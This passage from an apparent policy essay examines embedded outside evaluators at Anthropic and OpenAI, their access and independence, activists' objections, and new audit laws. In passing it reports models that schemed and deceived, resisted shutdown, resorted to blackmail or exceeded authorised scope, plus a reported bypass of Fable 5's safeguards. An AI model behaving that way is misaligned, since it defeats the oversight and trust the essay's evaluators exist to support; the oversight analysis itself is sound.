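| Independence | Partly: outside nonprofits, without full editorial control | No: other business with Anthropic | Largely, though personal ties and free model use remain |
| Several organisations | Partly: two, on one subject | Partly: three at Anthropic, with unequal access | Partly, for the same reason |
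| Openness | No | Doubtful while Anthropic can withhold approval | Largely, depending on the redaction categories |
| Protection from retaliation | Partly: METR needed no fee, but did need access | Weak: Anthropic controls both pay and access | Partly: METR needs no fee, but does need access |
| Access | No | Unsettled in October | Largely, except for model architecture |

The letter's minimum allows direct payment as long as it doesn't depend on the findings, so the joint business group is the clearer problem for Accenture. An evaluator could follow the payment rule and still have the same incentives as the auditors in Gujarat, whose clients paid them and could replace them. The fourth condition addresses that weakness better, because an evaluator has no assurance of funding after a harsh report if its client can decline to renew the contract.

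METR's lack of access to model architecture is harder to judge. The letter allows exceptions only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, which doesn't include architecture. But if Anthropic also keeps these details from its own risk assessors, METR still has the same access they do.

The letter also gives developers considerable discretion to redact, since it allows redactions that protect critical interests in intellectual property, security or public safety. McCandlish defended the November cuts on similar grounds. The signatories might dispute whether those interests were critical, but the letter provides no way to resolve that disagreement.

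Direct contact with the board could help in such a case. Directors can see evidence that the company won't publish, and they can change what the company does. METR could tell them that a redacted finding was more serious than it looked in public. The developer's managers would then find it harder to suppress the finding, though this would not directly reassure readers.

Several people who run evaluation organisations and a member of METR's policy staff signed the letter in a personal capacity. Their organisations could gain work and influence if developers met the conditions. But the signatories also warned that embedded evaluations can't meet every need for oversight and should not replace wider access for independent researchers, a warning they would have had little reason to add if they only wanted more contracts.

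### Talking to employees

Embedded evaluators can learn a lot from conversations with staff, if staff feel safe having them. Two former OpenAI employees, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, linked their dismissal in October 2026 to contact with evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was still committed to embedding evaluators.

According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that this would let the company cut corners on safety unnoticed. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals. A company has to be able to act against leaks, and an employee who shares a real safety concern may also break a rule. But employees who think that contact with an evaluator could get them fired will avoid it, whatever OpenAI's reason for the dismissals was.

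In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. As ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes them:

- Apollo Research will look at whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and error.
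- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models while OpenAI is training them.

The four evaluators working with OpenAI cover a wider range of subjects than the summer pilot did. Depending on the work, they can see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish them. Someone who hears only that four evaluators work with OpenAI might assume that all four are checking its safety claims for the public.

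Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Its embedded staff must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages.

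OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. That may be enough for routine questions, but it would be much less useful to an employee who thinks managers are hiding a problem, because the evaluator would have to tell the company about the contact first.

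Anthropic, by comparison, encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, apart from the excluded categories. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of organisations but concluded that the arrangement did not meet Altman's promise of employee-like access. He thought it might well satisfy the White House accord. OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the accord, which asks for less than Altman promised.

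### When being there is reassuring in itself

An evaluator's presence inside an AI company can reassure people before the evaluator has found or published anything. Anthropic compared its programme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it admitted that the comparison was imperfect. Anthropic chose METR and invited it in, whereas bank examiners have legal powers and don't need the bank's permission to stay.

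Anthropic's programme has only six evaluators, while large banks have whole teams of resident examiners who rotate. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the programme but argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time just keeping up with what they could now read, and thought Anthropic should add evaluators as its models became more capable.

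Suppose a company has 1,000 relevant documents, five of which would reveal a serious hidden problem if there were one. Evaluators who read 100 documents at random would have about a 41% chance of seeing at least one of the five. If the chance of such a problem was 20% beforehand, a clean report would lower it to 12.9%. A reader who assumed that employee-level access reveals 95% of such problems would estimate the remaining chance at 1.2%.

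METR would search where it expected to find problems, so it should do better than a random reader. Its presence may also make the company more careful, since employees know that someone outside the usual chain of command could read what they write. But the arithmetic shows that a phrase like "employee-level access" can be misleading, because people will think the evaluators have checked everything they were allowed to open.

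Embedding also revives the mistaken belief that METR oversees the major developers and would warn the public of anything alarming. METR tried to correct this belief when it denied being an auditor. At Anthropic, METR now has the access and freedom to give such a warning in many cases. Anthropic says that METR will publish its risk assessments, but no reported term obliges METR to warn the public. A month without a warning could mean that METR found nothing alarming, hadn't looked yet, or was still arguing about redactions.

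Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Apollo, which later signed one of the OpenAI agreements, wants embedded evaluators to assess a developer's specific safety claims and publish whether the evidence supports or refutes each one. For example, an evaluator might assess the claim that the company's monitoring would catch an agent that tried to disable it. The evaluator's presence should not make anyone more confident in a claim that nobody has assessed.

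Apollo also warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. To help readers spot these problems, evaluators could announce at the start which claims they will assess, how many people will do the work and when they will report. If no report appeared by then, readers would know which result was missing and could ask the developer why.

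## Which activist objections the practices answer

Even an evaluator with an employee's access and the right to publish can't stop a developer from releasing a model. Some campaigners conclude that evaluators do more harm than good by making AI companies look supervised when nobody can restrain them. Better caveats and contracts answer some of these campaigners' objections, but others would remain even if every evaluator followed every practice.

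### The case against evaluators

Gabriel Alfour made this argument at length in a 2026 essay. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, and advises ControlAI, an AI policy nonprofit. He wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because he thinks it could cause human extinction.

In explaining how evaluations would make AI safer, Apollo Research assumed that regulations would require independent audits, and action when an evaluation found something worrying. Alfour replies that no such regulations exist, and that evaluators' work is worth little until someone else wins them, because nobody has to act on a bad result. He thinks evaluators also make such regulations less likely by using up money and talent that could go into campaigning for them.

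Alfour also thinks evaluators ask the wrong side for proof. In 2023, leading AI experts warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction, though they disagreed widely about how likely this was. He thinks that warning is reason enough to stop the research until companies can prove it won't kill everyone. Evaluators instead let development continue unless somebody shows a particular model is dangerous.

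Finally, Alfour argues that evaluators only appear independent, because developers control their access to models and the staff on both sides share friends and career paths. Unnamed insiders told him they couldn't publicly criticise AI companies without losing that access. He searched evaluators' websites for the word "extinction" and found no results for the UK's AI Security Institute, one for Apollo and two for METR. He believes people take this silence as confirmation from neutral experts that the situation isn't urgent.

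In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI policy organisations in general. He thinks they worry too much about seeming respectable, when most politicians and voters have never heard of the extinction risk. If he is right, an evaluator could write perfect caveats in every report and still give false assurance by never mentioning the worst outcome.

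Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US has a more practical objection. In an exchange reproduced in *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?*, she recalled that people once expected evaluation results to shock lawmakers into action. She now thinks no scientific result can do that, because people know too little about frontier AI to understand what a result means. She argues that findings have to come with policies and enforcement. Jim Babcock replied that evaluations also help experts keep track of what AI can do. That is a good reason to run them, though a much more modest one than changing the law.

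Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also wants to halt the development of superintelligence, wrote *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They are friendlier to evaluators than Alfour is and recommend improvements to their methods, but they argue that current methods can't reliably forecast what future models will be able to do or robustly assess the risks from autonomous systems. In an earlier paper, they said developers should state and justify every assumption behind an evaluation. METR's assurance checklist covers part of this, although METR often has to take the justification on trust.

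### What defenders of evaluation reply

Several readers answered Alfour in the comments under his essay. One listed laws that already regulate AI, including the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and laws in Texas and South Korea. The commenter said evaluators had often helped get such laws passed, but gave no examples.

The list shows that AI is no longer unregulated, but Alfour had asked for compulsory independent audits and compulsory action after a bad result. The reply succeeds on audits, because Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires them from 2028. It mostly fails on compulsory action, since few of these laws let anyone hold back a model because of an evaluator's findings.

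Other commenters argued that evaluators are building the means of enforcing future laws. Legislators find it easier to require an existing test than to order someone to invent one. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, had a similar aim from early on. Her *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* described how her team would identify the most plausible way for a system to cause a catastrophe, work out what abilities the model would need, and set a concrete threshold based on them. Companies could then agree on the safety measures they would take before crossing it. Each would feel less pressure to rush because it could expect the others to stop at the same point.

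Developers' safety policies already contain thresholds of this kind, which a legislature could make binding. METR's policy director, Chris Painter, called these thresholds conditional red lines in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025).

This reply works for laws that depend on what a model can do, but it helps much less with the law Alfour wants. A government could enforce a ban on training very large models by monitoring computer chips and data centres, without measuring any model's abilities. *Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool*, which is sympathetic to testing, also warns that evaluation is much less useful without commitments and penalties. Evaluators have spent several years developing evaluations, but those commitments and penalties may not follow.

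Whether evaluators have slowed regulation is a separate question. Alfour offers little evidence that donors would have funded campaigns if evaluators hadn't existed, and he advises ControlAI, the alternative he recommends. One commenter thought evaluators' need to stay on good terms with the companies could plausibly make useful regulation less likely, but said Alfour hadn't shown how.

Alfour also admits that ControlAI uses some test results. It cites work by the research group Palisade on models that resist shutdown, and Anthropic's finding that models sometimes resort to blackmail. These are experiments too, and the second comes from a developer. So campaigners can use demonstrations of danger, but not reports that a model isn't dangerous yet.

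One reader used this to argue against evaluators. Someone who knows little about AI and hears that today's model can't cause a catastrophe may stop worrying about AI altogether, and regret it when a stronger model arrives. The reader suggested that sharing mainly the information that alerts people to the danger might be more cooperative.

If an evaluator such as METR followed that advice, and people knew that it suppressed reassuring results, they would have good reason to discount its alarming ones too. A better remedy is to say how soon a reassuring finding will go out of date, as METR did when it said it expected its conclusions about companies' internal agents to change within months.

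A commenter replied to the objection about shared staff that Alfour should criticise what evaluators do, not whom they have lived or worked with. Alfour answered that personal ties are still evidence, particularly when so much of the relationship is confidential. Ties alone don't show that anyone slanted a report, and METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence that METR can be blunt.

But people who share a background can overlook the same problem even when they aren't trying to please anyone. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Miranda Bogen and two co-authors, who fear that evaluators and developers' staff form an ideological "monoculture" with similar views about which risks matter. The reply therefore answers an accusation of corruption but not one of shared blind spots. More evaluators from other fields would help with the blind spots, whatever rules METR adopts about friendships.

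### Who has to prove what

Alfour and the evaluators disagree more about what should happen when the evidence is weak than about the evidence itself. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 60% of the dangerous ones. If developers may release any model that nobody has shown to be dangerous, they can release 88, including eight dangerous ones.

Now suppose the test and its results stay the same, but they may release a model only if its chance of being dangerous is below 1%. They can't release any, because even a model that passes the test has a 9.1% chance of being dangerous. The public avoids all 20 dangerous models but also goes without the 80 harmless ones.

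Which rule is better depends on the stakes. Suppose that a harmless model brings a benefit *B*, a dangerous one does harm *H*, and *q* is the chance that a model is dangerous. Releasing it is worthwhile on average only if $(1-q)B > qH$, which is the same as

$$q < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

At 9.1%, release makes sense only if the harm from a dangerous model would be less than ten times the benefit from a harmless one. That might be true of a model whose worst fault is giving bad advice. If the harm is human extinction, *H* is so large that hardly any test could justify release, which is roughly Alfour's position. Someone who thinks current models can't do nearly that much damage can find the same test good enough. Evaluators' caveats help people estimate *q*, but they can't settle how large *H* is or who should decide.

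A commenter objected that evaluators didn't put the burden of proof on the public. In common-law countries, companies may generally do what no law forbids, so people who want a new restriction have to persuade legislators. The commenter is right about the law, and evaluators didn't move the burden. But evaluators may still make the arrangement seem more reasonable than it is, because a company that invites them in appears to be meeting a burden of proof it doesn't have.

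The same commenter compared AI with medicines, where American law shifted the burden in stages. From 1938, a company had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug if the agency didn't object in time. Since 1962, it has had to show that the drug works and wait for approval. Congress passed the 1962 law after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly telling the manufacturer that its evidence was inadequate.

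Apollo Research took a similar view of its own evidence when it declined to assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. Unlike Kelsey's objection, which by law kept thalidomide from going on sale, Apollo's refusal had no legal force, and Anthropic released the model anyway.

Evaluators can concede the activists' main premise in a caveat without changing anything. The UK institute says it doesn't aim to call any system safe, and Alfour quotes this as an admission in his favour. Both agree that nobody has proved these models safe. The institute made this point in a report to stop people from reading too much into its tests, while Alfour thinks the lack of proof should have kept the models from being built.

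### Whether outsiders have ever stopped a model

Alfour wrote that, as far as he knew, outside evaluations had never forced a company to do anything. He believed that no model had been blocked, delayed or constrained before release because of such an evaluation. The table lists the public cases most relevant to this claim, up to the start of December 2026.

| Model | What happened | Who found the problem |
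|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Apollo advised against release; Anthropic released a later version | An outside evaluator, before release |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic withdrew both after a US government order | Reportedly outside researchers, after release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI withheld the model | OpenAI |
| New Anthropic models, November 2026 | Anthropic put off release by six weeks | Anthropic |

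The case of Claude Opus 4 comes closest to refuting Alfour. Anthropic's system card for the model reported that Apollo had tested an early version, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against deploying it. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem in the version it released. So an outside evaluator did object before release, and the public got a different version. But Anthropic was free to ignore the advice, and there is no public sign that it delayed the launch.

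British and American government testers have also found flaws that developers then fixed before release. Alfour's claim is too strong if "constrained" includes such repairs, but these cases don't contradict him if it means forcing a company to do something it didn't want to do.

A US government order did lead Anthropic to shut down Fable 5. According to Happy Mag's *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown*, researchers had reportedly found a way round the model's safeguards that let it identify software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Three days after the launch, the government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of millions of users, so it switched the model off for everyone. Fable 5 came back 18 days later with new filters, and Anthropic agreed to work more closely with the government on testing before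 future releases.

Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access To Fable 5* reports that the company said it hadn't received detailed reasons for the order. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that exposed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and it said other public models could find the same ones without any trick.

This episode is an exception to Alfour's broader claim only if the unnamed researchers count as evaluators. It does not affect his claim about models before release. In one respect it supports him, because the finding had an effect only after a government with legal powers acted on it. It also shows why evidence still matters when governments have such powers, since outsiders had little evidence for judging whether the order was justified.

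The two longest delays before release came from developers' own findings. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it told users about its work. She described a trade-off in which a model that gives up less easily may also be more willing to go beyond its instructions.

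CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes Anthropic's delay. Dario Amodei wrote that the company had found that its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, weren't yet good enough for more capable models. He also said that Anthropic had limited its employees' use of a model while it strengthened its monitoring. METR, SecureBio and Accenture had evaluators at the company by then, but Amodei didn't credit any of them with the finding in his account.

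Their presence may still have made Anthropic more careful, and confidentiality could hide other cases in which an outsider's private warning changed a company's plans. But on the public record, Alfour is right that no outside evaluation has clearly blocked or delayed a model's release. Developers have held models back, but they did so by their own standards and can end the delay by the same standards.

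### Each objection against each practice

The next table compares Alfour's objections with the four practices as evaluators now follow them. "Partly" means the practice reduces the problem without removing it.

| Objection | Caveats | Reporting poor conditions | Publication rights | Refusing developers' money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has to act on a bad result | Untouched | Untouched | Partly | Untouched |
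| The public has to prove danger | Partly | Partly | Untouched | Untouched |
| Evaluation takes resources from campaigns for new laws | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Possibly worse |
| Contracts stop evaluators from warning people | Untouched | Untouched | Answered under the best terms | Untouched |
| Evaluators depend on developers for access | Untouched | Partly | Partly | Untouched |
| Staff on both sides share friends and careers | Partly | Untouched | Untouched | Partly |
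| Silence about extinction sounds reassuring | Partly | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

Secrecy is the only objection that any of the practices fully answers. Alfour quotes Barnes on the nondisclosure agreements that covered METR's early tests. METR's current terms at Anthropic resolve that complaint, but it still applies to evaluators such as SecureBio, which need approval to publish.

Publishing a bad result can also embarrass a developer, worry its customers and give a regulator a reason to investigate. These effects depend on how much attention the report gets, and a developer that expects to earn billions from a model can tolerate some bad press.

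Refusing to draw a conclusion answers the objection about the burden of proof better than an ordinary caveat does. When Apollo declined to assess Opus 4.6, it left Anthropic without an outside finding to support its claim that the model was well aligned. If every evaluator did this whenever a test was too weak, developers would have to make the case for safety themselves, and readers could see how much of that case depended on trusting them. Developers could still release a model without an evaluator's conclusion.

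Alfour complains that charities and taxpayers pay for testing that companies get for free. METR's rule against taking developers' money makes this worse, and it may also put METR in competition with campaign groups for the same donors. The rule answers the accusation that companies pay METR for good results, which Alfour doesn't make. A compulsory levy on developers would remove his objection without bringing back the incentive to please a client, but evaluators can't impose one on their own.

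Disclosing personal ties and refusing gifts from developers' employees reduces the worry about shared staff but doesn't remove it. When evaluators report poor testing conditions, readers can better see how dependence on developers for access has limited the work. Publication rights also help, but a contract that protects one report doesn't guarantee that the developer will invite the evaluator to write another.

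The complaint about silence is easier to answer than Alfour suggests, and somewhat unfair. Counting a single word is a poor measure of what an organisation says about a danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) discusses how a misaligned model could start a rogue deployment inside an AI company or poison its successor. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has spoken about misaligned AI in the US Senate. METR's mission statement refers to catastrophic risks.

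Still, few members of the public know that "loss of control" could end in everyone's death. An evaluator who believes this could say so at the top of a report, next to the statement of what it tested. It could write, "We found no sign that this model could escape human control. Many experts believe that future systems might, and that this could lead to human extinction." Adding this would take little work and would show readers more accurately what the evaluator thinks. The developer might object, and whether the evaluator kept the warning anyway would help show how independent it is.

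### What voluntary practice can't supply

None of the practices guarantees that an evaluator will get access to the next model. Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies, and even a government can be refused access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the two companies wouldn't let the UK's AI Security Institute test their new models. The institute has no legal power to require testing, and this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

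Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied the same problem in 12 African evaluation projects. They distinguished authority over a test's design from authority over the computing, data, funding and model access needed to run it. Groups with only the first never achieved more than partial independence. An evaluator in that position can be a respected participant but may have no control over whether the work continues. In a joint exercise by several countries' AI safety institutes, Kenyan staff wrote new test tasks and translated data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran any of the models.

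Publication rights don't oblige anyone to publish, either, and no voluntary practice fixes what a developer must do after a bad result.

These gaps make each other worse. Suppose a developer expects a good report to be worth $10 million in public trust and a bad one to cost it $40 million. It will invite an evaluator only if it thinks the chance of a bad report is below 20%. If evaluators become blunter, so that a bad report costs $90 million, it will invite one only if it thinks that chance is below 10%. A developer that puts the chance at 15% would therefore agree to the gentler evaluation but refuse the blunter one.

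Without guaranteed access, stronger consequences can drive away the developers that most need testing. Evaluators can partly avoid this by testing public models or by announcing which companies have refused access. If a law compels access, developers can't refuse, and evaluators can be as blunt as the evidence warrants.

Competition also limits what companies will do voluntarily. Amodei described Anthropic's delay as a way to encourage others to follow, and suggested that the company wouldn't stand by while its rivals overtook it. A developer that holds back a model bears the whole commercial cost, while everyone shares the gain in safety. Even a company that wants to act on bad results may stop doing so once it starts falling behind its rivals.

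### What the new laws require

Legislators have begun to fill some of these gaps. Many American bills rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), expert bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems against set requirements. The table lists the main laws and proposals. Its American entries are based on a survey by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Rule | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
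| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No evaluations; sets up state approval of IVOs |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | No evaluations; a voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs |
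| FRONTIER AI Act (US) | Introduced July 2026 | Checks on very large developers every six months by licensed IVOs |
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers must evaluate models that pose systemic risks |

Illinois's law goes furthest of the American laws that have passed. Large developers will no longer be able to refuse an audit altogether, and their auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies. But the law doesn't specify which body will decide who qualifies. A yearly audit can also miss a lot, since a developer might release several models between audits. As Kalkar and colleagues describe the law, it doesn't require developers to wait for the auditor's conclusion before releasing a model.

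California's laws deal more with evaluators' quality than with their power. To earn the state's approval, an IVO must show expertise, independence and documented methods. That could make it harder for a company to pass off a superficial check as a serious one. But SB 813 doesn't guarantee approved evaluators any access, because developers don't have to use them.

Connecticut's pilot could make false assurance more harmful. A company that passes can use the verification as supporting evidence if someone sues it. This rewards companies for taking part, but if the test was weak, an injured person may have to overcome an official-looking document that proves very little. The state would need to make sure the court sees the evaluator's caveats along with the result.

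The European rules come closer to what Alfour says is missing. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to bring in outside evaluators for the most serious risks, with some exceptions. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to such a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and call on the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. Voluntary evaluators lack this combination of access and enforcement. But the Commission must find a reason to act, so a model can go on sale before anyone has shown that it is safe.

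Kalkar and colleagues propose a fuller system for IVOs. The evaluator would state in advance what evidence it needs, and if the company objected, a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. The company and the body supervising evaluators would get the full report, while the public would get a standard statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations. This would amount to a duty to publish, though campaigners would probably want to see more of the evidence.

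Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid official result, so that a company can't improve its outcome by withholding information. If a law had also barred companies from releasing a model with that result, Apollo's statement about Opus 4.6 would have had an effect like Kelsey's objection to thalidomide. Kalkar and colleagues don't propose such a law, and leave it to lawmakers to decide which risks justify intervention. They think current bills focus too much on catastrophe and neglect everyday harms, while Alfour has the opposite complaint.

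Anthropic has proposed its own draft bill, which would keep the burden of proof on the public. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government could act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, with the potential to kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. It couldn't act if an evaluator only thought such a disaster possible, or had too little evidence to rule it out.

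Amodei's proposals of November 2026 are closer to the activists' demands. According to CyberScoop, he was open to limiting the computing power available for AI research, but preferred a rule that would block the training and release of new models until developers had built matching safeguards. New legislation could let a federal centre decide when a pause was warranted. Bad findings would then have binding consequences for training as well as release. But Amodei wants development to resume once the safeguards are good enough, while Alfour wants superintelligence banned.

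Public opinion may make stricter laws possible. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by Kalkar and colleagues, 86% of Americans supported compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if they slowed development. This supports Alfour's belief that campaigning for laws can succeed, though accepting slower development is very different from supporting a ban.

None of the audit laws would satisfy someone who wants development stopped, because each assumes that companies will keep building more capable models. A law that required proof of safety before training could satisfy them at first, because nobody can supply such proof with present methods and the law would therefore work as a ban. Evaluators' own caveats would be among the best evidence that a company hadn't met the standard. To lift the ban, someone would have to judge that a company had met the standard, which would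 require much better evaluations than anyone can do now.
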